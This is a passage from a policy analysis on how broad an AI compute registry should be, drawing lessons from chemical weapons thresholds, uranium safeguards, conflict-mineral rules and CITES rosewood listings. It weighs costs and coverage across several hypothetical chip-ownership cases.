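| over 12 million TPP | over about 750 | register every chip, report transfers and large rentals, keep job logs, accept inspections |
| 1.2 to 12 million TPP | about 75 to 750 | declare sites, totals and main uses once a year |
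| under 1.2 million TPP, including a single gaming card | under about 75 | none |
| any amount intended for a prohibited purpose | any | covered by the purpose clause |

The upper threshold is the one BIS uses for remote access. The lower is a tenth of it, the same ratio as between the two Schedule 2 thresholds. A cluster of 75 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. Subsidiaries' chips would count towards the parent company's total. A three-year rule like the one for thiodiglycol would stop an owner from leaving the top tier by selling a few chips before the annual count.

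A university with 64 H100s would have no routine duties. A rendering firm with 2,000 RTX 4090 Ds, or about 9.4 million TPP, would file a short declaration each year. The authority would contact someone with one gaming card only if there was evidence of a prohibited use.

The IAEA's timing goals are also worth copying. Inspectors should visit more often where a dangerous training run would take less time. An annual visit might be enough for 750 H100s, but at the same utilisation 10,000 of them could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, so they would need continuous records or very frequent checks.

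Ansari argues that the right standard for hardware is tamper-evident assurance, as in IAEA verification. Determined owners could still interfere with the hardware, but doing so should leave signs. This standard is easier to meet than perfect security, but it works only if inspectors return soon enough to see the signs and governments act on them.

The purpose clause needs the most adaptation. The chemical treaty presumes that a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose. That presumption would not work for chips, which have far too many innocent uses to list. A clause for chips would instead have to name the uses it prohibits, such as designing a biological weapon on any processor or secretly training a model above a legal limit. It would let courts punish someone who ran a downloaded model on one server for a prohibited purpose, but it would rarely help officials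 find that person beforehand.

The condition about quantities works better for some chip uses than for others. If one H100 can read a CT scan in three seconds, 5,000 H100s could read 144 million scans a day, so it would be hard to believe a hospital network that claimed to need them all for scans. But a company that sells access to a language model could justify almost any number of chips by predicting more customers.

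### Compute and uranium

Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the analogy between compute and uranium. Their case for governing compute rests on four properties, which are a useful test of the analogy.

| Property | Uranium for weapons | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | enrichment can leave traces that inspectors can sample | large data centres are visible, small clusters mostly are not |
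| Excludable | whoever holds the material can keep others from using it | the same is true of chips, though people can rent them remotely |
| Quantifiable | weight and enrichment largely determine its usefulness in a bomb | speed is measurable, but the danger also depends on software |
| Concentrated supply | many mines, few enrichment companies | one dominant fabricator of advanced chips |

The comparison holds up well for excludability and supply. Chips are even easier to account for in one respect, because each chip keeps its serial number and is either present or missing. Chemicals disappear in reactions, reactors consume uranium-235 and produce plutonium, and some radioactive materials decay quickly, so inspectors have to reconcile accounts that are always changing. Their measurements are also imperfect. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within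 1%, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go missing within the margin of error.

The comparison is much weaker on how much danger a given quantity represents. Eight kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as fifty years ago, and sarin has not become more toxic, but the danger of 750 H100s depends on the algorithms and models available to their users. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fell threefold each year, a significant quantity would shrink from 8 kg to under 100 grams in four years, and no inspectorate could keep up. Sastry and colleagues recommend revisiting the controlled technologies periodically. The chemical treaty's five-year reviews would be far too infrequent for this.

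Evidence of how chips are used is also harder to obtain. Inspectors at a chemical plant can take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Even good evidence may come too late, because a state can recover stolen plutonium but cannot recover every copy of a model by seizing the cluster it was copied from.

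A centrifuge is arguably a better comparison for an AI chip than uranium is. The same centrifuge can make reactor fuel or, after more rounds of enrichment, material for a bomb. Like a chip, it remains usable afterwards, and its owner can change its purpose without moving it. The IAEA concentrated on nuclear material for decades and began asking systematically about the manufacture of centrifuge parts only after Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered, whereas a chip scheme would have to start with the chips themselves.

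Sastry and colleagues would use compute controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. Nerve agents and bomb material clearly pose such risks. For AI, the case for acting early is strongest for the largest clusters, where a graded scheme would impose its strictest requirements.

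## Conflict minerals and rosewood: what wide coverage cost

An ink maker with 800 kg of thiodiglycol is below the chemical treaty's minimum for declaration. The American rule on conflict minerals has no minimum. A publicly traded company that puts a few milligrams of gold in each of its products has to ask where the gold came from, just as a jeweller who buys gold by the tonne does. The members of CITES, the convention that regulates trade in endangered wildlife, also chose wide coverage when they listed about 300 species of rosewood together in 2016. For almost three years, a guitar maker needed a permit to export an instrument with a rosewood fingerboard. There were good reasons for covering so much in each case, but the rules put costs on people who had nothing to do with the harm.

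### The American and European mineral rules

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) make money from mines, for instance by charging miners for access. In July 2010 the US Congress tried to reduce that income through section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The section covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the DRC and the nine countries that border it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, issued the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports under it in 2014.

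*Conflict Minerals* (2024) describes the procedure. It is the last report on the rule from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A company first decides whether any of its products need one of the four metals to work or to be made. If so, it asks its suppliers where the metal came from. If the answers suggest that the metal may have come from the region and is not scrap, the company must trace the source, try to find out whether armed groups benefited, and publish a report. It can still buy the metal whatever it finds.

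Enforcement has since weakened. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that making companies say their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff announced in 2017 that they would not recommend action against companies that left out the tracing step. According to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*, that policy remains in place, although companies must still make the initial inquiry.

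The European Union's regulation of 2017 covers the same metals at a different point in the supply chain.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Region | the DRC and nine neighbours | conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere |
| Who has duties | companies that report to the SEC and make products needing the metals | importers of the ores and metals |
| Minimum | none | yearly import volumes, such as 5 tonnes of tin ore or 100 kg of unrefined gold |
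| Finished products | covered through their manufacturer | not covered |
| Duties began | first reports in 2014 | January 2021 |

A company that imports ten million phones into the EU, each containing a gram of tin, brings in 10 tonnes of tin but has no obligations under the regulation. Macchi, in *Regulation 2017/821 on Conflict Minerals*, considers this exemption for companies further down the supply chain the regulation's most important weakness.

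### What American companies spent and learned

In June 2026 French Hill and Bill Huizenga, Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), urged President Trump to end, waive or narrow the American rule. Their letter cites an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours trying to comply. The estimate comes from a newspaper report of August 2015, so it covers the early years, when companies were still setting up their systems. Divided among the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, it comes to about $540,000 and 4,500 hours each. It is unclear whether the total includes what suppliers spent answering the companies' questions.

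The companies learned little for this money. GAO reviewed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023, and estimates that 97% of companies had asked where their minerals came from and 63% had reached a preliminary conclusion. Of those that went on to trace the minerals, 62% could not determine the source. A phone company may be several suppliers away from the smelter and even further from the mine.

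The rule had some benefits, which the letter to Trump leaves out. Industry representatives told GAO that it had led companies to learn more about their supply chains, and Congolese officials valued the attention it brought to the conflict. A 2020 study found that households near mines with traceability schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, although they did not feel safer.

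### Violence and lost work in eastern Congo

To test whether the rule reduced violence, GAO compared territories in eastern DRC month by month from July 2004 to December 2022. GAO counted a territory as exposed to the American law if the territory was in one of three provinces where the Congolese president banned mining for about six months from September 2010, or if it had a mine in the conflict zones on a US State Department map. GAO controlled for lasting differences between territories, events that affected all of them in the same month, and changes in factors such as mineral prices and rainfall. If the law had worked, violence should have fallen in the exposed territories relative to the others after July 2010.

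GAO found no such fall. In the average exposed territory with gold mines, the monthly chance of a violent event was between 43% and 95% higher than before the law. A 10% monthly chance, for example, would have risen to between 14% and 20%. GAO found no similar rise around small tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and a separate analysis found no effect on violence in neighbouring countries.

The SEC disputed some of these methods, and GAO made adjustments that barely changed the results. The analysis also cannot fully separate the effects of the American law from those of the Congolese ban, because the ban started only two months later and helped to define the exposed territories.

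Other studies that GAO reviewed mostly agree with it. Parker and Vadheim found that before 2013, the law made armed groups more likely to loot and attack civilians. Bloem found that the probability of conflict in the DRC roughly doubled through 2016. The number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in Bloem's data also fell by 42% to 51%, and Bloem suggests that miners who lost their income had more reason to join an armed group. Baik and colleagues looked at the period after companies started filing in 2014 and found more mixed results. Conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but more likely in those with an average number of gold mines.

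Gold probably explains much of this pattern. The law covered both tin and gold, but it had real influence only over tin buyers, because most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the SEC rule doesn't apply. Gold is also easier than the other metals to carry, melt down and smuggle. Armed groups that earned less from tin could therefore move to gold.

The increase in violence near gold mines is stronger evidence against the rule than the fact that violence did not fall overall. Experts told GAO they would not expect a disclosure rule alone to reduce violence much, because the conflict is complex and entrenched. Armed groups also have other sources of income. The M23 rebels, for instance, earned about $27,000 a month from people carrying goods across one border crossing into Uganda.

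Chip controls have already caused a comparable shift. After the United States restricted shipments of chips to Chinese companies, some of them rented chips in third countries, so BIS extended its controls to remote access in November 2026. There is no evidence that the chip controls had violent side effects like those in the DRC.

### Leaving a country instead of checking it

The fall in mining jobs is consistent with buyers avoiding the whole region. A Rwandan mining minister told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market rather than a conflict-free one, because buyers left even where traceability schemes were in place. He represented an exporting country and had an interest in this argument, but manufacturers did have a reason to leave, since buying tin elsewhere let them skip tracing and avoid the risk of bad publicity.

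A chip seller could make the same calculation. Suppose a reseller earns 5% on each H100 at a price of $31,000, and a proper check on a buyer in Thailand costs $15,000. The reseller would earn $12,400 on an order of eight chips, less than the cost of the check, so it would refuse the order. It would earn $124,000 on an order of 80 and could afford the check. If it didn't have to check buyers in France, it would keep selling to small French firms while refusing identical firms in Thailand.

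There is limited evidence of this in the chip trade. After the November 2026 rule, TSMC and Samsung reportedly held back even some phone chips from Chinese customers, though phone chips seem to fall outside the rule's intended target. The companies were waiting for licences the rule required, whereas the mineral buyers were free to keep buying. It is still conjecture that chip sellers will refuse whole countries where most buyers are harmless. The November rule does give them a reason to, since BIS presumes that suppliers know of a prohibited use if a data centre won't answer their questions.

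IPIS opposes extending the Kimberley Process to other minerals. It argues in *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer* that yes-or-no certificates encourage buyers to withdraw, and that companies should instead keep identifying and reducing risks. The American mineral rule relied on this kind of due diligence and buyers still seem to have left, so replacing certificates with it may not be enough to keep them.

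Letting sellers share the cost of a check might help more. The SEC allows a manufacturer to rely on an independent audit of the smelter, where metal from many mines comes together, instead of investigating every mine. If ten chip sellers shared one $15,000 audit of a Thai data centre, each would pay $1,500, and the order for eight chips would be profitable again. But a single false certificate would mislead all ten. Global Witness reported in 2022 that the most widely used traceability scheme in the DRC had let minerals from unapproved mines, including some occupied by armed groups, be tagged as if they came from approved ones.

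### Fixed costs and the EU's thresholds

Checks also cost small firms more in proportion to their size. The European Commission's *Review of the functioning and effectiveness of Regulation (EU) 2017/821* (2024) estimates that an audit costs a mineral importer between €8,000 and €10,000, which is significant for a small business. The EU's thresholds exempt most importers. In 2022, only 477 (6%) of the 8,286 companies that imported the four metals or their ores reached a threshold. The thresholds are low enough for those companies to account for at least 95% of the volume. Auditing each of them once would cost about €4 million to €5 million, compared with €66 million to €83 million for all 8,286 importers. To cover the last 5% or less of the volume, authorities would have to supervise another 7,809 companies.

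An importer can avoid the thresholds by splitting its shipments between member states and staying below the limit in each. The Commission is testing a system that lets national authorities compare customs data.

The regulation as a whole has had little visible effect. Researchers for the review found that few people in the DRC or Colombia had heard of it and could not identify a direct impact in either country. In most checks on importers that belonged to industry schemes, the importer could not say which country its minerals came from. An evaluation by IPIS and the peace organisation PAX had already found disappointing results in 2023 (IPIS, 2024). IPIS's *The EU Conflict Minerals Regulation* attributes the weak results to smelters outside the EU, which supply most importers and often do not disclose where their minerals come from. If so, the regulation would probably do no better if it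 covered the other 7,809 importers.

If every chip owner needed an audit costing $10,000, a firm with eight H100s would pay about 4% of the value of its chips, a university with 64 would pay 0.5%, and a cloud company with 5,000 would pay less than 0.01%. These percentages are hypothetical. No chip registry exists, so nobody has measured what one costs small cloud firms or universities. The November rule does put locally owned cloud companies in Malaysia at a disadvantage to American-owned ones, but because of their ownership, not their size.

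A chip scheme could copy the EU and set its threshold to cover 95% of computing power. This would suit a registry meant to find large training runs. But the remaining 5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would be about a million chips, and anyone with something to hide would try to qualify for the exemption. The EU has the same problem if the smallest importers buy from the riskiest mines.

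### Why CITES listed a whole genus

CITES puts species in appendices according to how much protection they need. Appendix I generally bans commercial trade in wild specimens. Appendix II allows trade with permits, and it can include a species that is not at risk if officers cannot tell it apart from an at-risk species.

In 2016 Argentina, Brazil, Guatemala and Kenya proposed that CITES regulate the whole genus *Dalbergia*, which includes many of the trees called rosewood. According to their proposal, in CITES's *Consideration of Proposals for Amendment of Appendices I and II* (2016), CITES already regulated 61 of about 304 species. Even experts sometimes struggle to tell the species apart, and customs officers were unlikely to identify the species of a plank or a table leg. Officers could, however, distinguish *Dalbergia* from other trees sold as rosewood, so the genus was the smallest group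 that the four countries expected them to recognise.

Woodworking Network's *New rules would stop illegal rosewood wood trade* reports that smugglers had exploited the narrower list by deliberately labelling regulated wood as an unlisted species. With the whole genus in Appendix II, mislabelling no longer helped them, because an officer could ask for a permit for any *Dalbergia*. The proposers also had conservation reasons, since a UN assessment had concluded that all the Central and South American populations appeared to qualify for listing.

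The listing took effect on 2 January 2017 (International Wood Collectors Society, 2017) and excluded species already in Appendix I. It added *Dalbergia sissoo*, which is widely grown on plantations in India and neighbouring countries and used for handicrafts and furniture. Its growers had to deal with permits largely because their wood resembled that of other species.

### Mislabelled boards

A customs officer inspecting server boards has a similar problem. An H20 may look much like an H100 once a heat sink is in place, and a smuggler could mislabel either. If officers can identify a board only by its label, a scheme might reasonably require records for every data-centre AI board, including those below the performance threshold.

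According to a CITES document on rosewood, there was still no reliable way to identify *Dalbergia* products by species. Chips are easier to check because a technician can switch the board on and measure its speed. The American policy for selling chips like the H200 to China already requires an independent laboratory to test a sample from each shipment. A certification scheme could therefore cover look-alike boards provisionally and release any that pass a test. Testing every parcel at a busy port would take too long, but an officer could choose a few boards from each large shipment.

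Chip controls are good evidence that governments cover more of a product when they are uncertain about it. The clearest example is BIS's presumption that advanced logic chips are AI chips. As with rosewood, the wider rule makes lying less useful but burdens ordinary products, such as television processors. It is less certain that mislabelled boards are common enough to justify wide coverage at the border, because many diverted chips may travel with accurate labels and a false statement about the buyer.

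### How musical instruments became exempt

Rosewood is a traditional material for guitars, and clarinets are often made from a related species. The original terms, reproduced in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES rosewood listings* (2017), exempted non-commercial exports of up to 10 kg per shipment. A guitarist could take one instrument on holiday without a permit. But a maker selling a guitar abroad needed a permit even if the only rosewood was a fingerboard weighing a few hundred grams, and an orchestra could exceed the 10 kg limit if it shipped its instruments together.

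CITES members agreed to change this in Geneva on 28 August 2019, according to *CITES Update 2019* (Paul, 2020), an account from the guitar maker Taylor. Most of the evidence on the burden comes from the industry, which had campaigned for the change for three years. YourClassical's *Musical instruments to be exempt from restrictions on heavily trafficked rosewood* (2019) also calls the permit process burdensome but does not measure the burden.

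The new text in CITES's *Draft Revised Annotation #15, Proposed Definitions, and Draft Decision* (2019) exempts finished musical instruments, parts and accessories. The 10 kg limit now applies to other finished products, whether or not the export is commercial, and counts only the weight of the listed wood. Someone can export a jewellery box with 2 kg of rosewood without a permit, but a table with 40 kg still needs one, as do logs and planks. The exemptions took effect on 26 November 2019. According to NAMM's *CITES Adopts Exemption for Musical Instruments from Rosewood Restrictions* (2019), they do not apply to Brazilian rosewood, which remains in Appendix I.

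The exemption is easy to apply because CITES defines an instrument partly by its place in the international customs code, which officers already use. Its effect on the trees was less clear when members approved it. According to CITES's *Annotation #15* (2020), the same meeting asked for a study of the exemption's effects on trade and conservation, subject to funding. A later CITES progress report described case studies that were still in development.

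### Chips inside servers, cars and consoles

A chip scheme needs its own rule for finished products, rather than a copy of the rosewood exemption for finished guitars. People are unlikely to take thousands of guitars apart for their fingerboards, but H100s are normally used in servers, and a server's owner can remove the chips and sell them. Exempting "finished parts" would be even worse, because an AI accelerator board is a finished part. American controls already cover computers that contain restricted chips, so the need for a strict rule on servers is well established.

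The customs code would help less with computers than it does with instruments, because its general headings do not separate AI servers from office servers. A better test would copy CITES, which counts only the listed wood in a product. An authority could add up the TPP of the covered chips in each machine and consider how easily someone could remove them.

Consoles and cars are likely to pass such a test. A console's processor is normally below 4,800 TPP, and nobody markets it for data centres, so the American rules already exclude it. Cars may become a harder case as their computers improve. If each new car had a 5,000 TPP chip, 10,000 cars would contain as much computing power as about 3,200 H100s. But that power would be spread among thousands of drivers and hard to use for training, so registering them would serve no purpose. It would make sense to exempt the chips only while they are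 in a car, so that a dealer selling 10,000 loose car computers would have to report them.

This is mostly conjecture, because chip controls have produced little evidence about cars. But governments are starting to need definitions for such products for other reasons. S&P Global's *Trump directs pursuit of critical minerals agreements, not tariffs* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips and "their derivative products" that do not help build up the American technology supply chain. Officials administering the tariff have to decide which products count as derivatives, but a definition written to collect revenue may not suit a registry.

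An exemption for finished products also needs a limit on bulk purchases. In 2010 the US Air Force linked more than 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles to make a supercomputer. A chip registry should cover an order of that size, even though it would have no reason to cover a single console.

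## Narrow or broad: the costs of each, tested on hard cases

A registry that covers game consoles will include some that only ever run games, while one that exempts them will miss a buyer who links 1,700 together. Any scope will lead to some errors of both kinds, so it matters how much harm each kind does. Over-inclusion makes owners spend money on compliance and give the authority private information such as their addresses, and officials spend time on harmless hardware. The expected harm from under-inclusion is the harm that coverage would have prevented, multiplied by the chance of that harm.

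### When to stop adding chips

A simple rule is to extend coverage one group of chips at a time, for as long as the expected harm averted exceeds the added cost. A group is worth covering if

*p* × *s* × *r* × *H* > *C* + *P* + *E*

Here *p* is the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, *s* is the share of that risk from this group, *r* is the fraction of that share that coverage would prevent, and *H* is the damage in dollars. *C*, *P* and *E* are the yearly costs of compliance, lost privacy and enforcement.

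The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a scheme already covers everyone with more than 750 H100s, and the next group to consider is 10,000 owners with 75 to 750 each. Covering one owner costs $3,000 a year in compliance, $1,000 in lost privacy and $1,000 in enforcement, or $50 million a year for the group. A catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, 1% of the risk comes from this group, and coverage would prevent a tenth of the group's share.

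| Yearly probability of catastrophe | Expected harm averted | Yearly cost | Cover the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1 million | $50 million | no |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $50 million | no |
| 0.5% | $50 million | $50 million | break-even |
| 1% | $100 million | $50 million | yes |

Expert opinion does not settle which row is right. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, but the yearly chance depends on the period this covers. Spread evenly over 20 years, it is about 0.53% a year, which makes the group just worth covering, but over 30 years it is 0.35%, which is too low. The damage from extinction would also far exceed $10 trillion. At $1 million a life, it would be about $8 quadrillion, which lowers the break-even probability to about one in 160,000 a year.

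Suppose extending the scheme to five million owners of gaming cards would cost $40 each per year, or $200 million in total. Suppose also that 0.1% of the risk of catastrophe comes from these owners, and that coverage would prevent a hundredth of that share. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, covering them is not worthwhile even if the catastrophe is certain. If it would do $8 quadrillion, covering them becomes worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe reaches 0.25% a year. A calculation that gives so much weight to extinction should also include the small chance that a government uses a worldwide record of computing to entrench itself permanently.

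The rule is more reliable for ranking groups than for deciding where to stop, because *p* and *H* are the same for every group and drop out of the comparison. With these numbers, a dollar spent on the 10,000 larger owners prevents 400 times as much harm as a dollar spent on gaming cards, whatever the probability of catastrophe. The ranking still depends on *s* and *r*, which are also guesses.

The rule also treats the groups as independent, although an evader can switch from a covered group to an uncovered one. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the problem of uncontrolled acquisition solved only when every chip that could contribute to a violation has entered the regime. Covering half of an evader's options may therefore avert almost none of the substantial harm that covering all of them would. An authority should test likely substitutes together as well as one by one.

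### Removing chips and adding them

*OHGOOD* gives one argument for including a chip when it is unclear whether it belongs on the register, and one for leaving it out, but does not choose between them. The argument for including it is that an official can easily delete an entry later, but someone would have to find the chip before adding it years after its sale.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains why missing chips are hard to find. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the final customer, some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through distributors and resellers. Following every chip's paperwork would not be feasible, particularly because it is hard to establish who is liable after a resale. The paper suggests that auditors trace a random sample instead. They could then estimate how many chips have gone missing, but they could not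 locate the missing chips outside the sample.

If recording a chip at the factory costs $5 and tracing it later costs $200 (also invented figures), recording it is cheaper whenever the chance of needing to find it exceeds 2.5%. In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) similarly would set a comparatively low threshold for registering data-centre chips, because the registry would cost little and would make it much easier to extend oversight if the chips proved more dangerous than expected.

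*OHGOOD* argues for leaving doubtful chips out because a smaller scope requires less of everyone and so may win more agreement. If a broad scope keeps a country from joining, the authority may lose track of all the chips there, including those that a narrow scope would have covered. Deleting an entry also does not erase copies that people have already made of the owner's details.

A smaller scope helps less if only chipmakers have to report than if every owner does. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities making chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so recording chips at the factory would require cooperation from only a few firms and governments, while reporting by every owner would require far more. The difficulty of adding chips to the scheme later is therefore a good reason to keep broad production records, but not a good reason to inspect broadly.

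### Privacy, small users and concentrated power

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute governance:

- exclude small-scale computing and hardware that is not for AI
- use practices and technology that protect privacy
- restrict compute in advance only where penalties after the harm would be inadequate
- review thresholds and lists at least once a year
- put substantive and procedural safeguards into law

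The first guardrail exempts nearly all hardware. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. They acknowledge that gaming cards could become harder to distinguish from AI hardware, and that a motivated developer might link many gaming cards together despite the loss of performance. In that case, they think governments should rely more on other policies. They also recommend using large, governable computers to develop defences against dangerous uses of small ones.

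They worry about privacy because people now do almost everything with computers, so a record of someone's computing can reveal a great deal about their life or business. They would limit identity checks to direct purchasers of large amounts of cloud computing, excluding those purchasers' own customers. The American order of 2023 included plans for such checks on foreign customers renting enough computing to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimate that this much computing would cost at least $100 million, though their own assumptions of $5.60 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation imply about $520 million. No university laboratory or start-up would have come close to that threshold. In future, hardware might let a regulator check whether a job complied with the rules without revealing anything else about it.

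Concentrated power is harder to guard against. A central record attracts spies and thieves, companies may capture the regulator, and officials may use their control over computing to suppress dissent. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, conclude that "some things are better ungoverned". Their suggested safeguards, together with those of Sastry and colleagues, include legal limits on what a regulator can ask for and from whom, judicial review, internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

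Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their draft treaty, but argue that without it, perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This is a serious argument if the treaty would prevent superintelligence, but it does not help justify a broad registry that only records chips, or one aimed at lesser harms.

### Targeted and comprehensive deployment

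Security hardware can also be deployed narrowly or broadly. Aarne and Petrie study "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a small processor sealed in with the AI chip can prove what the chip has done or block certain jobs. A targeted deployment would put this processor only in chips of particular concern, such as those going to places with a high risk of smuggling or to data centres that train the most powerful models. A comprehensive deployment would put it in every new data-centre AI chip.

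With a targeted deployment, a developer could prove how much compute went into a model and which safety tests it passed, but nobody could prove that there were no secret training runs on ordinary chips elsewhere. A comprehensive deployment could come much closer to proving this if governments also took a census of older chips and supervised some of them.

Even the comprehensive version would probably exempt gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie think it would be impractical to recall the cards people already own, and that restrictions on new ones would do little to stop malicious users. They also expect such users to be unable to obtain the parameters of powerful models if the hardware protects those parameters. That looks optimistic, because developers have been publishing open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones.

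Broad hardware coverage could, in theory, reduce the need to keep records on people, because it would matter much less who owned a chip if every chip blocked forbidden jobs. But Aarne and Petrie think chips would still need some tracking, because inspectors would have to check them for tampering. It may also be impossible to write a program that determines whether any given computation is dangerous. A model that finds software flaws, for example, does the same work for a defender as for an attacker.

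### Four scopes and seven cases

The table applies four possible scopes to seven imaginary cases. The catastrophe-only scheme covers anyone who owns or rents more than 750 H100-equivalents. The wider-harms scheme reviews systems that could be used for repression or similar harms, and collects energy reports from sites of 500 kW or more. The supply-chain scheme records every chip above the American performance thresholds from packaging to scrapping, but stops tracking gaming cards once they are sold at retail. The graded scheme uses the tiers modelled on the chemical treaty. It requires yearly declarations at 75 H100-equivalents and full duties above 750, and it includes a purpose clause.

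| Case | Catastrophe only | Wider harms | Whole supply chain | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one RTX 4090 gaming card | no | no | until its retail sale | no |
| weather supercomputer with 2,000 H100s | yes | energy use | every chip | full duties |
| university laboratory with 64 H100s | no | no | every chip | no |
| police facial recognition on 64 H100s | no | review of the use | every chip, but not the use | only if the purpose clause prohibits the use |
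| 800 of 5,000 H100s in Japan, rented by a Chinese company | yes | energy use, and the renter's use if harmful | chips and owner, but not the renter | full duties |
| Chinese-made chips in Malaysia, equal to 1,000 H100s | yes | energy use | only if the factories report | full duties |
| 800 second-hand A100s | no | no | only those registered earlier | yearly declaration |

The supply-chain scheme covers the gaming card because the manufacturer does not know whether it will go to a gamer or to someone assembling a cluster.

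All four schemes cover the weather supercomputer, but for different reasons. The energy reporting duty applies because of the electricity the computer uses now, and the catastrophe-only scheme applies because the weather centre could switch the same chips to training language models. If the centre used ordinary processors instead of AI chips, only the energy reporting duty would apply.

Whether narrow and broad schemes would treat the university differently depends mostly on the threshold. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, even a catastrophe-only scheme would cover it. The American government has preferred to leave such buyers alone. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* reports that when the government introduced its small-order exemption in January 2025, it said most orders fell below the exemption's limit, especially those from universities, medical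 institutions and research organisations.

No threshold on computing power can separate the police cluster from the university's. The graded scheme could cover the police cluster through the purpose clause, but only if governments agreed to prohibit something their own police might want to do.

The supply-chain scheme misses the Chinese renter unless it also records rentals. But checking customers also burdens data centres that have no restricted customers, as the American rule of November 2026 shows. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises anyone who owns, operates, finances or supplies a data centre outside the United States, even in an allied country, to check whether any of its customers have restricted ownership. A Japanese operator with no Chinese customers, for example, must still be able to show that it has none.

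A supply-chain scheme misses the Chinese-made chips if the Chinese factories do not report, while a scheme that starts from the owner can cover them through the Malaysian government. But the owner may have a reason not to declare them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned in May 2025 that using Chinese-designed advanced chips such as Huawei's Ascend "risks violating" American export rules. If a registry passed its entries to BIS, the owner could be reporting itself by declaring the cluster. An authority that wants a complete count may have to promise not to share such entries.

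The second-hand A100s are equivalent to about 250 H100s. A supply-chain scheme that began in 2027 would list only the chips that earlier owners had declared. Under the graded scheme, the present owner declares the total, so there is no need to reconstruct past sales, although a dishonest owner can still leave out the second-hand chips.

### Limiting a wrong first choice

Exemptions are the quickest correction, but they only help with over-inclusion, and people can disguise themselves to qualify. rebuilding.tech pointed out that under the American exemption for small orders, which BIS has since removed, a smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars and receive 1,700 H100s a year, then worth $42.5 million. It proposed lowering the limit to 200 for riskier destinations unless the chips had extra security features. A smuggler would then have needed nine shell companies to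 get 1,700 chips without those features, which would still have cost very little compared with the chips. An exemption by size works only if the authority can tell which companies are under common control.

Scheduled reviews can correct a scope that is too narrow or too broad. Sastry and colleagues cite the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which must review its list at least every two years, though they want yearly reviews for compute. Officials must consider the threshold at each review, but they don't have to change it. Similarly, BIS is taking comments on its November rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review, but can leave the rule unchanged.

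An expiry date has more force. Aarne and Petrie describe chips whose operating rules would lapse after a set period, such as three months, so that every owner had to install the current version. If renewal required every major state's approval, one state could demand concessions by threatening to refuse, since the other states' chips would stop working. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules while negotiations continue. A registry could use an expiry date with less danger, because the chips would keep running if its rules lapsed.

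If members could amend the scheme without consensus, they could fix a bad definition even when a few of them prefer to keep it. The chemical treaty allows this for its schedules, but the diamond scheme does not. Aarne and Petrie note that under a unanimity rule, the most risk-tolerant member decides how strict the system is. Majority voting carries a different risk. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, a state with fewer than 34 can't block it alone, so the others could pass a rule aimed at the chips that state uses. Major states would probably insist on a veto for this reason.

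A scheme could also include a ratchet, under which its rules can only become more permissive. That would reassure states joining a broad scheme, but it would prevent members from extending the rules to a chip that turned out to be dangerous.

Separate certificates for separate harms would keep a mistake in one area from spreading to the others. The "High Security" certificate that rebuilding.tech proposes is a useful model. BIS would grant it to a chip model if the exporter can verify where the chips are or limit their usefulness for dangerous work, and could revoke it if someone found a way round the protection. A registry could attach this certificate to a chip's entry, along with others for energy or labour standards. If officials revoked one, the chip would stay on the registry. Some owners would face several sets of inspectors, but a disagreement about labour standards would not delay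 a rule about training runs.

### The best case for each scope

A catastrophe-only scheme has the clearest justification for acting before anyone has done wrong. Governments usually let people use a technology and fine them if they cause harm, but nobody could pay for a catastrophe. Most of the relevant computing power belongs to a few companies that can afford to comply, so the scheme can be strict without affecting many people. It is also the easiest of the four to explain to a government that distrusts the others.

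The case for a wider-harms scheme does not depend on how likely anyone thinks catastrophe is, because some of the harms are already happening. The line between wider harms and catastrophe is also less clear than supporters of a narrow scheme suggest. Scher and colleagues themselves list mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression as ways in which AI could lead to an extreme concentration of power. An authority that ignored small surveillance systems might therefore miss the early stages of such a catastrophe.

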